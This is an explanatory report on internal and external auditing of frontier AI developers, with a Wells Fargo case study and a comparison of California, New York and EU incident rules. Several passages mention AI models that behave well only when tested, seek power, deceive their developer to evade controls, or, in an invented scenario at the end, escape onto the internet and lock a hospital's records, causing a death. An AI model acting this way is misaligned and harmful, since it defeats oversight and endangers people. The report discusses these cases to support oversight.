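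The auditing profession's remedy is combined assurance. Under the IIA's standards, the chief audit executive must coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. In practice, this means listing the main risks, noting who checks each one, and sending auditors to cover the gaps. Many companies find this hard, often because they have blurred the boundaries between the three lines. In 2024, Schuett saw a more basic obstacle at AI developers, which had little assurance work to coordinate because hardly anyone examined how they governed themselves, although outsiders tested their models.

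### Criticism of the model and evidence from other industries

Most listed companies use the Three Lines Model, and it is especially common in finance. Schuett cites two critiques of it. Arndorfer and Minto, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2015, argued that first-line staff in banks had strong incentives to take risks, while the second and third lines often lacked the independence or expertise to restrain them. They proposed adding supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line. Leech and Hanlon argued in 2016 that the model gives too small a role to the chief executive and the board, and proposed five lines that include both.

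The complaint about incentives applies strongly to AI developers, where many staff own shares whose value depends on the next release. A fourth line would be harder to provide, because AI supervisors are new and have far less power and far fewer staff than banking regulators. Davies and Zhivitskaya, whom Schuett also cites, still called the model "the most carefully articulated risk management system" so far.

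An audit can also be for show. Scholars have long suspected that companies gain legitimacy from being seen to have an external auditor, even if the audit has little substance. Schuett accepts that the same could be true of internal audit.

Studies in other industries have mostly linked internal audit to benefits such as better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Carcello and colleagues (2020) associated it with a fall in perceived risk, and Steinbart and colleagues (2012) found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. However, many of these results are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. Managers may also perceive less risk when the actual risk has not fallen. None of the studies concerns rare disasters, the harm that worries people most about frontier AI, and nobody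 has studied an internal audit team at an AI developer.

### Schuett's argument

Schuett lists five problems in governing frontier AI. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, released models are hard to keep safe, and models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. The risks are hard to estimate because many have no precedent. Finally, developers had neglected ordinary risk governance. Audit teams and risk committees were missing in 2023, and Schuett still found no public sign of them in 2024.

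Internal audit mainly addresses the last two problems on the list, poor risk assessment and poor governance, because an auditor can't make a model's capabilities predictable or recall a stolen copy. Schuett expects three benefits from internal audit.

The first is finding weak practices. A developer's tests for dangerous capabilities may mislead it in several ways, and Schuett suggests a response to each:

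- The developer may never have tested for a particular danger. Auditors can examine how it chooses its tests and find out through the Frontier Model Forum what other companies run.
- A laboratory result may say little about real use. Auditors can try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show how far to trust them.
- The people who built the model often test it too, and they want to release it. Auditors can attend the meetings where staff interpret the results, and challenge convenient readings.
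- A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Auditors with enough technical skill could look for such deception themselves.

Auditors could also hire outsiders to test the company's security by attacking it, and could check whether staff follow the safety framework. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the time all promised to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

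The second benefit of internal audit is that it keeps the board better informed, which matters more as boards take on more duties. After the 2023 crisis, for instance, OpenAI's framework gave the new board power to overrule executives on some safety decisions. Directors who hear only from those executives will rarely know when to use that power.

Third, auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she says so. The auditors don't work for the research lead and can take her concern to the board. They are also inside the company, so she can show them confidential evidence that might be dangerous to publish. Schuett admits that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

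Schuett also describes three limits, one of which is that audits add friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its risk assessment, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such delays may benefit the company too, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weak, because an audit of risk management would probably not have caught a chatbot's factual errors.

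Executives can also capture the auditors. Even if the auditors are formally independent, a chief executive can influence budgets, promotions or the wording of reports. At the bank Wells Fargo, a formally independent audit function failed to stop years of misconduct. Capture would be worst for whistleblowers, who might give their evidence to someone loyal to the people they are accusing. Schuett therefore also wants external auditors, independent testers and ethics boards.

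The third limit is that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett also found no established method for auditing a frontier developer. He suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

Schuett concludes that the benefits of an internal audit function outweigh these limits, which he sees as reasons to set it up carefully. He doesn't think every developer will create one voluntarily, so he expects regulation to be necessary eventually. The EU's code of practice has since asked signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management.

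### How to set up an audit team

Schuett did not specify what the auditors would do from day to day. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues addressed that question by describing four choices that a developer would have to make.

**What to audit.** The auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. The table simplifies the paper's comparison.

| Subject | Typical question | How soon the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | What the audit misses |
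|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do? | Soon, as people find new ways past safeguards | High | Theft of the model |
| Surrounding systems | Would staff notice an attack and stop it? | More slowly | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low | Whether the technical controls work |

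Governance audits are cheap but can reach badly wrong conclusions when used alone. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed a known flaw that the attackers then used. The strongest scheme in the paper combines all three kinds of audit and costs the most.

Internal audit can be done by a company's own employees or by an outside firm. Employees know the company well and can see secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may hope to sell it other services. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later split the work between its own staff and outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

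Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive evidence could stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone, while the specialists relied on written answers. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. This protects secrets but gives up some of the independence the outsiders were meant to provide. If only one person has seen the evidence and that person is under executives' influence, the specialists may never find out.

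Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Frontier developers have released major models roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit's findings may concern a model that the company has already replaced. Threats can change just as fast. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign that was carried out mostly by AI.

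A developer could repeat some audits every quarter, but each one takes time from the safety staff whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues would keep the annual audit as a baseline and add repeat audits for the fastest-changing risks, six-to-eight-week special reviews after a shock such as a serious incident, and automatic checks of logs and access controls. They would also revise the list of planned audits during the year, for instance every quarter. This would take little of other staff's time, because the chief audit executive would do most of the work.

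**What the auditors may see.** In principle, internal auditors see everything. At an AI developer that would include the model's trained parameters, and every extra person with access is another way for a thief to get them. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- Organisation charts, board minutes and policies show what the company intends. They are not very sensitive, and auditors should see them all.
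- Procedures and system documents show whether a control is well designed, but could help an attacker get round it.
- Interviews and incident records show whether staff really follow the procedures. At Boeing, documented procedures for the 737 MAX existed, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them.
- Logs, test results and the model itself give direct evidence of how the technology behaves, and are the most dangerous to lose.

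For the last group, the paper recommends a clean room, a closed computer environment that records what auditors do and prevents them from copying anything out. A developer can also limit how long auditors have access and how much they can see. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, read the hidden reasoning of two models. If the developer still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

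These preferences are sensible, but the paper bases them on professional standards and comparisons with other industries, and no AI developer has tested the full mix. It also gives little idea of the total cost. Its sample plan allots 100 days each to auditing cyber capability tests and safety filters, and 80 days to auditing incident response. If those are one auditor's working days, the three audits would take more than a year.

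### An illustration: the unannounced drill

The following audit is invented. Its subject is the emergency plan of a developer that serves its model through an API.

The auditors start with criteria, the standards against which they judge what they find. The company's plan provides two. After a severe alert, the shift leader must suspend the suspicious accounts within 60 minutes, without asking anyone's permission, and must reach the company's government contact within four hours.

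Only the chief audit executive, the chair of the board's audit committee and the head of security know about the drill. The auditors set up 20 test accounts, isolated from real customers and targets. At 02:10 on a Sunday, the accounts begin sending requests that look like attempts to find flaws in hospital software.

Monitoring raises a severe alert at 02:16. The engineer on duty reads it at 02:31 and calls the shift leader, who tries to suspend the accounts at 02:44. The software requires approval from a product manager, who is asleep and doesn't answer his phone until 04:05. The accounts are suspended at 04:07, 111 minutes after the alert. The shift leader then finds that the plan lists an out-of-date number for the government contact. She finds the right number and reaches the contact at 05:50, 26 minutes before the deadline.

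One bad night could be chance, so the auditors read the records of the last eight severe alerts outside office hours. They find that three suspensions took more than an hour. They also interview the shift leader and the product manager and examine the settings of the suspension software. An engineer had added the second approval in June, after a colleague suspended a large customer by mistake. The plan still reads as though the shift leader can act alone. In auditors' terms, the control is well designed but does not operate effectively.

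| Part of the finding | What the auditors report |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The shift leader suspends accounts alone, within 60 minutes |
| Evidence | Suspension took 111 minutes in the drill and more than an hour in three of eight real alerts |
| Cause | The software demands a second approval that the plan does not mention |
| Consequence | An attacker at night could have the best part of an hour longer than the board believes |
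| Rating | High |
| Recommendation | Remove the second approval in emergencies, correct the phone number, and repeat the drill within three months |
| Management's response | Accepts, but wants to keep the approval for the 200 largest customers |

The chief audit executive takes this to the audit committee and speaks to the directors without executives present. She advises against the exception because an attacker would gain most by stealing a large customer's account. The directors may still side with management, since a mistaken suspension could shut down a hospital or a bank. If they do, they will know the risk they are accepting, and the minutes will record it.

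The drill did not test whether an attacker whose requests looked ordinary would set off the alert. The head of security might also have warned the night shift, though an audit that nobody in security knew about could lead staff to shut down real services. Still, the drill revealed the second approval, which reading the plan would not have done. OpenAI could use similar drills to check whether its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts works at three in the morning.

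### External audits

Internal auditors can report what they find to the board, but customers and governments will normally not hear about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits to inform them as well. Auditors from other organisations would check a developer's safety claims using confidential information, compare its practices with relevant standards, and publish at least a summary. Boards and executives would get the full report.

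The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditors get | What they can detect | What they would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
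| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
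| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready for use. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began quickly. AAL-4 would suit cases where the parties don't trust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

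An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the fault in the invented drill. Its auditors read documents and interview key staff, and the relevant document said the shift leader could act alone. AAL-2 auditors might have found the fault, but only if they had chosen to examine account suspensions. Internal auditors can return to the same control every few months without negotiating a contract each time.

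Outside auditors are harder for a chief executive to influence than internal auditors, and they can compare several companies. They aren't fully independent if the developer pays them, because an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The paper calls for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit from more demand for audits. This doesn't invalidate their argument that self-checking has a poor record in other industries.

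The two proposals fit together, and Brundage and colleagues say external audits complement a company's internal safety practices. An internal team could find faults early and make sure managers fix them, while outside auditors could check whether that team is honest and competent. Reliable internal records would also reduce the outside auditors' work.

Outside groups have begun to examine developers' internal practices on a smaller scale. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face intrusion, which is short even for AAL-1. A METR review published in October 2026 reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

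### Which developers have an audit team

At least two frontier developers now have an internal audit team or are building one, as their job advertisements show.

*Head of IT SOX*, an Anthropic job advertisement from spring 2026, indicates that the company already has a head of internal audit. "SOX" is short for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The person hired would test the computer systems behind the accounts and report to the board and its audit committee, among others. A later Anthropic advertisement, *Head of Business Controls*, covers the financial side of the same work. Neither job involves checking whether a model is safe to release.

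OpenAI has described a broader role in its job advert *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, which was online in July 2026. The company was building an audit team "from the ground up" to cover cybersecurity, data and AI risks, including the governance of models, and to report to executives, regulators and the board. The post pays $342,000 to $380,000 a year plus shares, so one experienced auditor costs about as much as a cheap AAL-1 audit. *Operations and Compliance Audit Leader* advertises a second senior post.

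Whether a listed company must have internal auditors depends on the stock exchange. The New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit function that continually assesses risk management and internal controls. A company may outsource it, but not to the firm that audits its accounts, according to a Federal Register notice on Justia (2013). Newly listed companies have a year to comply. Nasdaq had no such rule in 2013 and had withdrawn a proposal for one after receiving comments, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements*. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* still describes the requirement as a New York Stock Exchange rule.

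Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports. Because Anthropic chose Nasdaq, its exchange's rules probably didn't require it to have an internal audit team, but the law on financial reporting gave it a strong reason to build one. That law may also explain why the advertised jobs are about accounts.

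Financial audit covers only part of what Anthropic's directors must oversee. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The directors can't judge from a report on accounting software whether they are meeting that purpose.

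Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are also listed on Nasdaq. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, so all three very likely have internal auditors, but those auditors may not examine AI safety. Microsoft's safety framework does commit the company to independent internal audit, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the top score on that point. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%.

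OpenAI's job advertisement is closest to what Schuett proposed, but it leaves some doubt about the team's independence. OpenAI lists the post under its finance department and wants the team to be both an independent provider of assurance and a "trusted advisor" to management. Internal auditors often give advice, which can be useful, but an auditor who helped engineers design a release check can't later give the board an impartial opinion of it. Gomez and colleagues would require a waiting period before staff audit controls they helped design, and OpenAI could apply the same rule to controls its auditors have advised on.

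## Internal audit at Wells Fargo

Schuett uses Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the US, as his example of auditors who were independent on paper. Its audit department had about 1,100 staff, and the chief auditor reported to the chair of a board committee. For years, the department gave good ratings to controls in a part of the bank where employees were opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

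Most of the detail in this section comes from two investigations. Wells Fargo's independent directors published the first as the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The second led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to issue its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) against two senior auditors.

### The sales scandal

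Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches. Its executives wanted to sell each household an average of eight products, such as savings accounts and credit cards. They set sales goals that they expected only half the regions to meet, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for falling short. Some opened accounts without customers' knowledge or forged signatures. Others moved a customer's money into an unauthorised account so that the customer seemed to be using it.

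The Los Angeles Times reported these practices in October and December 2013, according to Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020). The city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. In September 2016 the bank settled with the city and two federal regulators for $185 million in penalties. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between 2011 and the settlement.

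The OCC refers to millions of unauthorised accounts and puts the bank's loss at more than $3 billion. The number of accounts is an estimate, and lawyers for former executives have criticised the method used to calculate it, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

### What the auditors knew

David Julian became chief auditor in 2012. Paul McLinko, who reported to him, ran the audits of the Community Bank. The first row of the table is about an earlier chief auditor.

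| Date | What auditors learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Internal investigators reported that staff felt they had to cheat to meet sales goals, and suggested reducing or dropping the goals | The directors found no evidence that anyone passed the report higher |
| July 2012 | The head of investigations warned of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters" | Auditors didn't follow up; one assumed the investigators were doing so |
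| October–December 2013 | The Los Angeles Times published its articles | Auditors rated the team that handled sales allegations "Effective" |
| 2014 | A management committee listed sales practices among the bank's highest risks | Auditors examined telephone and online sales but not sales in branches, and reported no significant problems to the board |
| June 2015 | The OCC criticised the bank's limited audit coverage of sales practices | The bank promised a comprehensive approach and named McLinko among those responsible |

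Between 2014 and 2016, the department planned only one audit that would have tested sales practices in branches. In October 2015, four months after the OCC's criticism, McLinko approved removing sales practices from it. In November, and again in February 2016, the board's audit committee still received reports that the audit would cover sales practices. Julian testified that he learned of the change only in March 2016. Later reports to the committee described the audit as a review of account opening and didn't mention that anything had been dropped.

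Also in October 2015, auditors privately concluded that the bank's sales risk management needed improvement. According to the OCC, Julian did not tell the board. The directors were slightly less critical of the auditors, noting that an audit assessment in March 2016 listed sales practices among the areas needing work. The same assessment rated the retail arm's culture "Satisfactory", down from "Strong" in the previous two years.

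When the bank announced the settlements, Julian wrote to a colleague, "I'd like to be able to say we tested for activity like this". He added that he didn't think they had done so in the Community Bank.

### Checking procedures instead of results

In the December 2013 audit, auditors checked whether the bank received allegations, investigated them and dismissed the people responsible. It did, so they rated the process effective. They didn't examine individual allegations or ask bankers why they had cheated. A rising number of dismissals could therefore be taken as evidence that the controls worked, although it also meant that more employees were breaking the rules.

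An audit of pay in 2012 had the same weakness. Auditors read the bonus plans and concluded that measures of customer service adequately balanced the rewards for sales. They didn't interview any bankers about how the plans affected them. Until 2014 they also relied on the retail arm's own inspectors to visit branches, and audited the inspectors' work instead of the branches.

Auditors could have found the problem with a simple test of results, such as picking 200 new accounts at random and phoning the customers to ask whether they had wanted them. If 2% of new accounts were unauthorised, the chance that the sample included at least one would have been 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%. Some customers would not have answered or remembered, but even a few complaints would have justified a larger sample.

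The bank also tracked an indicator that was easier to check, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. This fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggested that many people had accounts they didn't want.

### Deference to the retail arm

Wells Fargo let its businesses largely run themselves, under the motto "run it like you own it". Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the Community Bank, had a record of strong financial results and resisted outside scrutiny. McLinko told his team that he wanted Tolstedt and her risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, to see audit as "more of a partner". He promised the two executives that reports to the board's committee would contain no surprises. Russ Anderson edited a draft audit report, and her changes appeared in the final version.

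Auditors told the directors' investigators that finding the root causes of the misconduct was the business's job, because it knew its own staff and data best. This narrow reading of the Three Lines Model left the question to the Community Bank's leaders, who had the most to lose from concluding that their own sales goals were to blame. The audit charter also required auditors to ensure that pay schemes encouraged the right behaviour, which was hard to do without asking why so many employees cheated.

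### What reached the board

The directors received some of the figures. Audit's quarterly reports to the board's audit committee were 50 to 150 pages long and mentioned sales allegations in most quarters. But the reports grouped these allegations with matters like embezzlement and false expense claims, and before 2014 nobody identified sales practices to the board as a major risk.

In May 2015, retail executives told the board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed 230 people after an investigation. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 departures over sales violations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. An earlier draft had included a statement that about 1% of staff had been dismissed, but it was deleted before the meeting. Julian told the same meeting that audits had found nothing systemic, according to the company secretary's handwritten notes.

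In 2015 the OCC, the bank's regulator, sent two letters warning about sales practices to executives but not to the board, according to its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017).

The directors had an interest in saying they had been misled. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that their report largely ignored the board's own part in the scandal. The directors did admit that they should have demanded more detailed plans and pressed harder for Tolstedt's removal. They could also have asked the chief auditor which branches his staff had tested.

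### The cases against the two auditors

In January 2020 the OCC charged Julian and McLinko with recklessly engaging in unsafe practices and sought penalties of $2 million and $500,000. It later raised these to $7 million and $1.5 million. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative judge recommended the higher amounts, and the acting head of the OCC imposed them in January 2025.

He found that both men had failed to plan adequate audits and had failed to alert their superiors or the board, and that McLinko had not stayed independent of the business he audited. He also faulted Julian, who advised the committee that recommended pay adjustments for poor risk management, because there was no evidence that in 2016 Julian had raised three adverse findings he knew about. The committee recommended cutting Russ Anderson's incentive pay by 4%, or $9,100.

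The auditors argued that they had met their profession's standards. The OCC replied that auditors at large banks also had to meet the OCC's own, stricter standards. Julian argued that his department had monitored the business while its controls were changing, but McLinko conceded in testimony that this monitoring couldn't show whether the controls worked. The auditors also argued that the board already had the information, so repeating it would only have overloaded the directors with paperwork. That argument has some merit, given what was in the quarterly reports, but it doesn't excuse telling the directors that an audit covered sales practices when it no longer did.

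In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian accused the OCC of blaming him to hide its own poor supervision and of raising the penalty because he wouldn't settle. He cited a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that management was the problem and that focusing on audit gave management a "free ride". The email is a fair reminder that management set the sales goals, but the examiner wrote it five months before McLinko narrowed the branch audit.

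The OCC had reason to shift blame, and it both brought the case and decided it. But the directors had described many of the same weaknesses in 2017, and some of the most damaging evidence came from the auditors' own emails and testimony.

Both men appealed to a federal court. In April 2025, before the court ruled, the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000 (OCC, 2025). Neither admitted wrongdoing (Inman, *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive*, 2025). If they work for a bank again, they must ensure that their audits are independent or objective (RegReport, *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator*, 2025).

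In October 2025 the OCC also dropped the $10 million penalty and industry ban it had imposed on Russ Anderson, according to Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* (2025). Julian takes his small settlement as a sign that the OCC never had a case. The settlement may also reflect the agency's new leadership, or doubts about whether courts would uphold its in-house hearings. However, in September 2025 a different appeals court upheld such a hearing in a case against two other bankers, according to Orrick's *Fifth Circuit upholds OCC enforcement action* (2025).

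### Safeguards for AI developers

The table compares the safeguards at Wells Fargo with those that Schuett and Gomez and colleagues propose for AI developers.

| Safeguard | At Wells Fargo | Proposals for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reporting to the board | In place, but the reports were misleading | Included |
| Authority to test results | In the audit charter, but auditors didn't use it on branch sales | Included: interviews, logs and tests of controls in live operation |
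| Distance from the audited business | Weak: an executive edited a draft report | Partly included: a waiting period before staff audit controls they helped design |
| Other sources for the board | Investigators' figures reached directors late | Included: external auditors, and whistleblowers who report to internal audit |
| Personal liability | Charges came more than three years after the settlements | Not among Schuett's remedies for captured auditors |

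Testing results would probably have mattered most, because direct reporting, though necessary, helps only if the auditors have something accurate to report. At TD Bank, auditors repeatedly reported faults that managers did not fix, whereas Wells Fargo's auditors never gave the directors a clear warning. A rule that auditors need the audit committee's approval before removing a high-risk subject from a planned audit could also have helped. AI developers especially need such a rule, because Gomez and colleagues want auditors to revise their plans during the year.

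The case for personal liability is less clear. Julian earned more than $12 million from 2012 to 2016, so his penalty was less than 1% of his pay. The bank's insurance covered his legal costs. The board acted faster than the regulator, cancelling his 2016 bonus in February 2017. An AI developer's board could make an auditor's pay depend on honest reporting without waiting for a new law.

Like Wells Fargo, an AI developer has a powerful business whose leaders want it to grow, and auditors who may want to be useful to them. OpenAI has advertised for an audit leader to be a "trusted advisor" to management, which is uncomfortably close to McLinko's word, "partner".

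The bank also had a dedicated team of government examiners, who could demand changes and applied detailed standards to its auditors. No AI developer has supervision like this. But the examiners made the same mistake as the auditors. In January 2010 they questioned Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints and accepted her answer that the bank's culture encouraged people to complain. The OCC's own review found that examiners had paid too much attention to the bank's processes and too little to the information they produced.

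Wells Fargo's auditors had an easier task in one respect, because they had thousands of cases to study and customers they could call. Auditors at an AI developer may have no past disaster to examine, and the victims of misuse may not be its customers. Those auditors would have to produce their own evidence through tests, such as applying for accounts with false documents or running an unannounced drill.

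## What the law now requires of developers

The rules for frontier AI developers are newer than those for banks and require much less. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with it. All of these rules cover planning for serious incidents and reporting them, but none requires customer screening or an internal audit team.

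Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Who must comply

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers all frontier developers, but most of its duties fall on "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, copies California's definitions. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit that probably excludes few developers that sell over the internet.

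The EU code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

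### Emergency plans

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The developer decides what the response will be. It doesn't have to name the person who can shut down a model, set thresholds for doing so, or hold drills.

New York requires developers to describe the same ten subjects "in detail". They must also register with a new state office and name three people the office can contact.

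Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to assigning responsibility for managing the response to serious incidents. They also commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, if necessary, when its risks are no longer acceptable. Each company defines for itself which risks are acceptable.

Both states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises quarterly drills must therefore hold them, but a statement like NVIDIA's, that a response "can involve" rollback, is almost impossible to break. The penalty gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. New York's requirement for detail may counteract this if the state enforces it.

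### Customer screening

A developer can comply with California's and New York's laws without checking who its customers are. When it releases a new model, it must publish any general restrictions or conditions on the model's use, but it doesn't have to impose any. Screening becomes binding under these laws only if a large developer includes it in its framework. The EU code lists limiting API access to vetted users as one of several possible safeguards.

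New York requires developers to identify their owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, a lower threshold than the 25% in FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner.

### Internal assurance and commitment 8

Both state laws require large developers to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure they carry out their frameworks, and how they use third parties to assess risks. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give the AI auditing profession time to develop, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no such requirement. New York also dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

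In California, large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks raise concerns anonymously, and must share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors one source of information besides executives' reports. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the concern with that director. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections.

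Commitment 8 is the part of the EU code that comes closest to internal audit. Signatories must divide up responsibility for overseeing the company's systemic risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance to the board or another independent body that the company's risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. This division is close to the Three Lines Model that Schuett recommended.

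Under the code, a company is presumed to have met the assurance part if it gives the job to, for example, a chief audit executive supported by an internal audit function. An equivalent to that function also qualifies, and a board sub-committee may hold the responsibility. The code's list of people who can share these responsibilities includes internal auditors only "if available". A signatory could therefore comply by using a sub-committee and an outside firm.

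That may be enough if the outside firm can test controls itself. If the sub-committee depends on executives for its information, the directors are no better informed than before. The drafters may have wanted this flexibility because few developers had an audit team in 2025. But the code gives a company without auditors little reason to hire any.

### What developers must report, and when

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

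| Rules | Event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
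| California | Any of these, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | Same |
| New York | The same events as California | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York | Any of these, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | Same |
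| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |

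The deception clause doesn't apply to tests designed to bring out deception. The EU deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. Signatories then update their report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. California and New York both considered larger penalties. California cut its maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The state penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither state's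 law sets a fine for failing to do so.

Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, so the public will learn little from them directly. California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028.

### One event under all three sets of rules

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer in San Francisco gives an agent a routine job on the company's own computers. The agent runs on a model that the company also sells in New York and Europe. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into a hospital's computer system in Lyon and locks the patient records. An ambulance has to go to a hospital further away, and the patient in it dies.

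At 09:00 on Wednesday 3 March, the developer's staff discover what the agent has done. The records are still locked, and other patients are in danger.

| Deadline | Rule | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | California and New York: imminent risk of death | A suitable public authority |
| Friday 5 March | EU code: critical infrastructure, if the disruption is irreversible | EU AI Office |
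| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | New York: loss of control causing death | New York's AI office |
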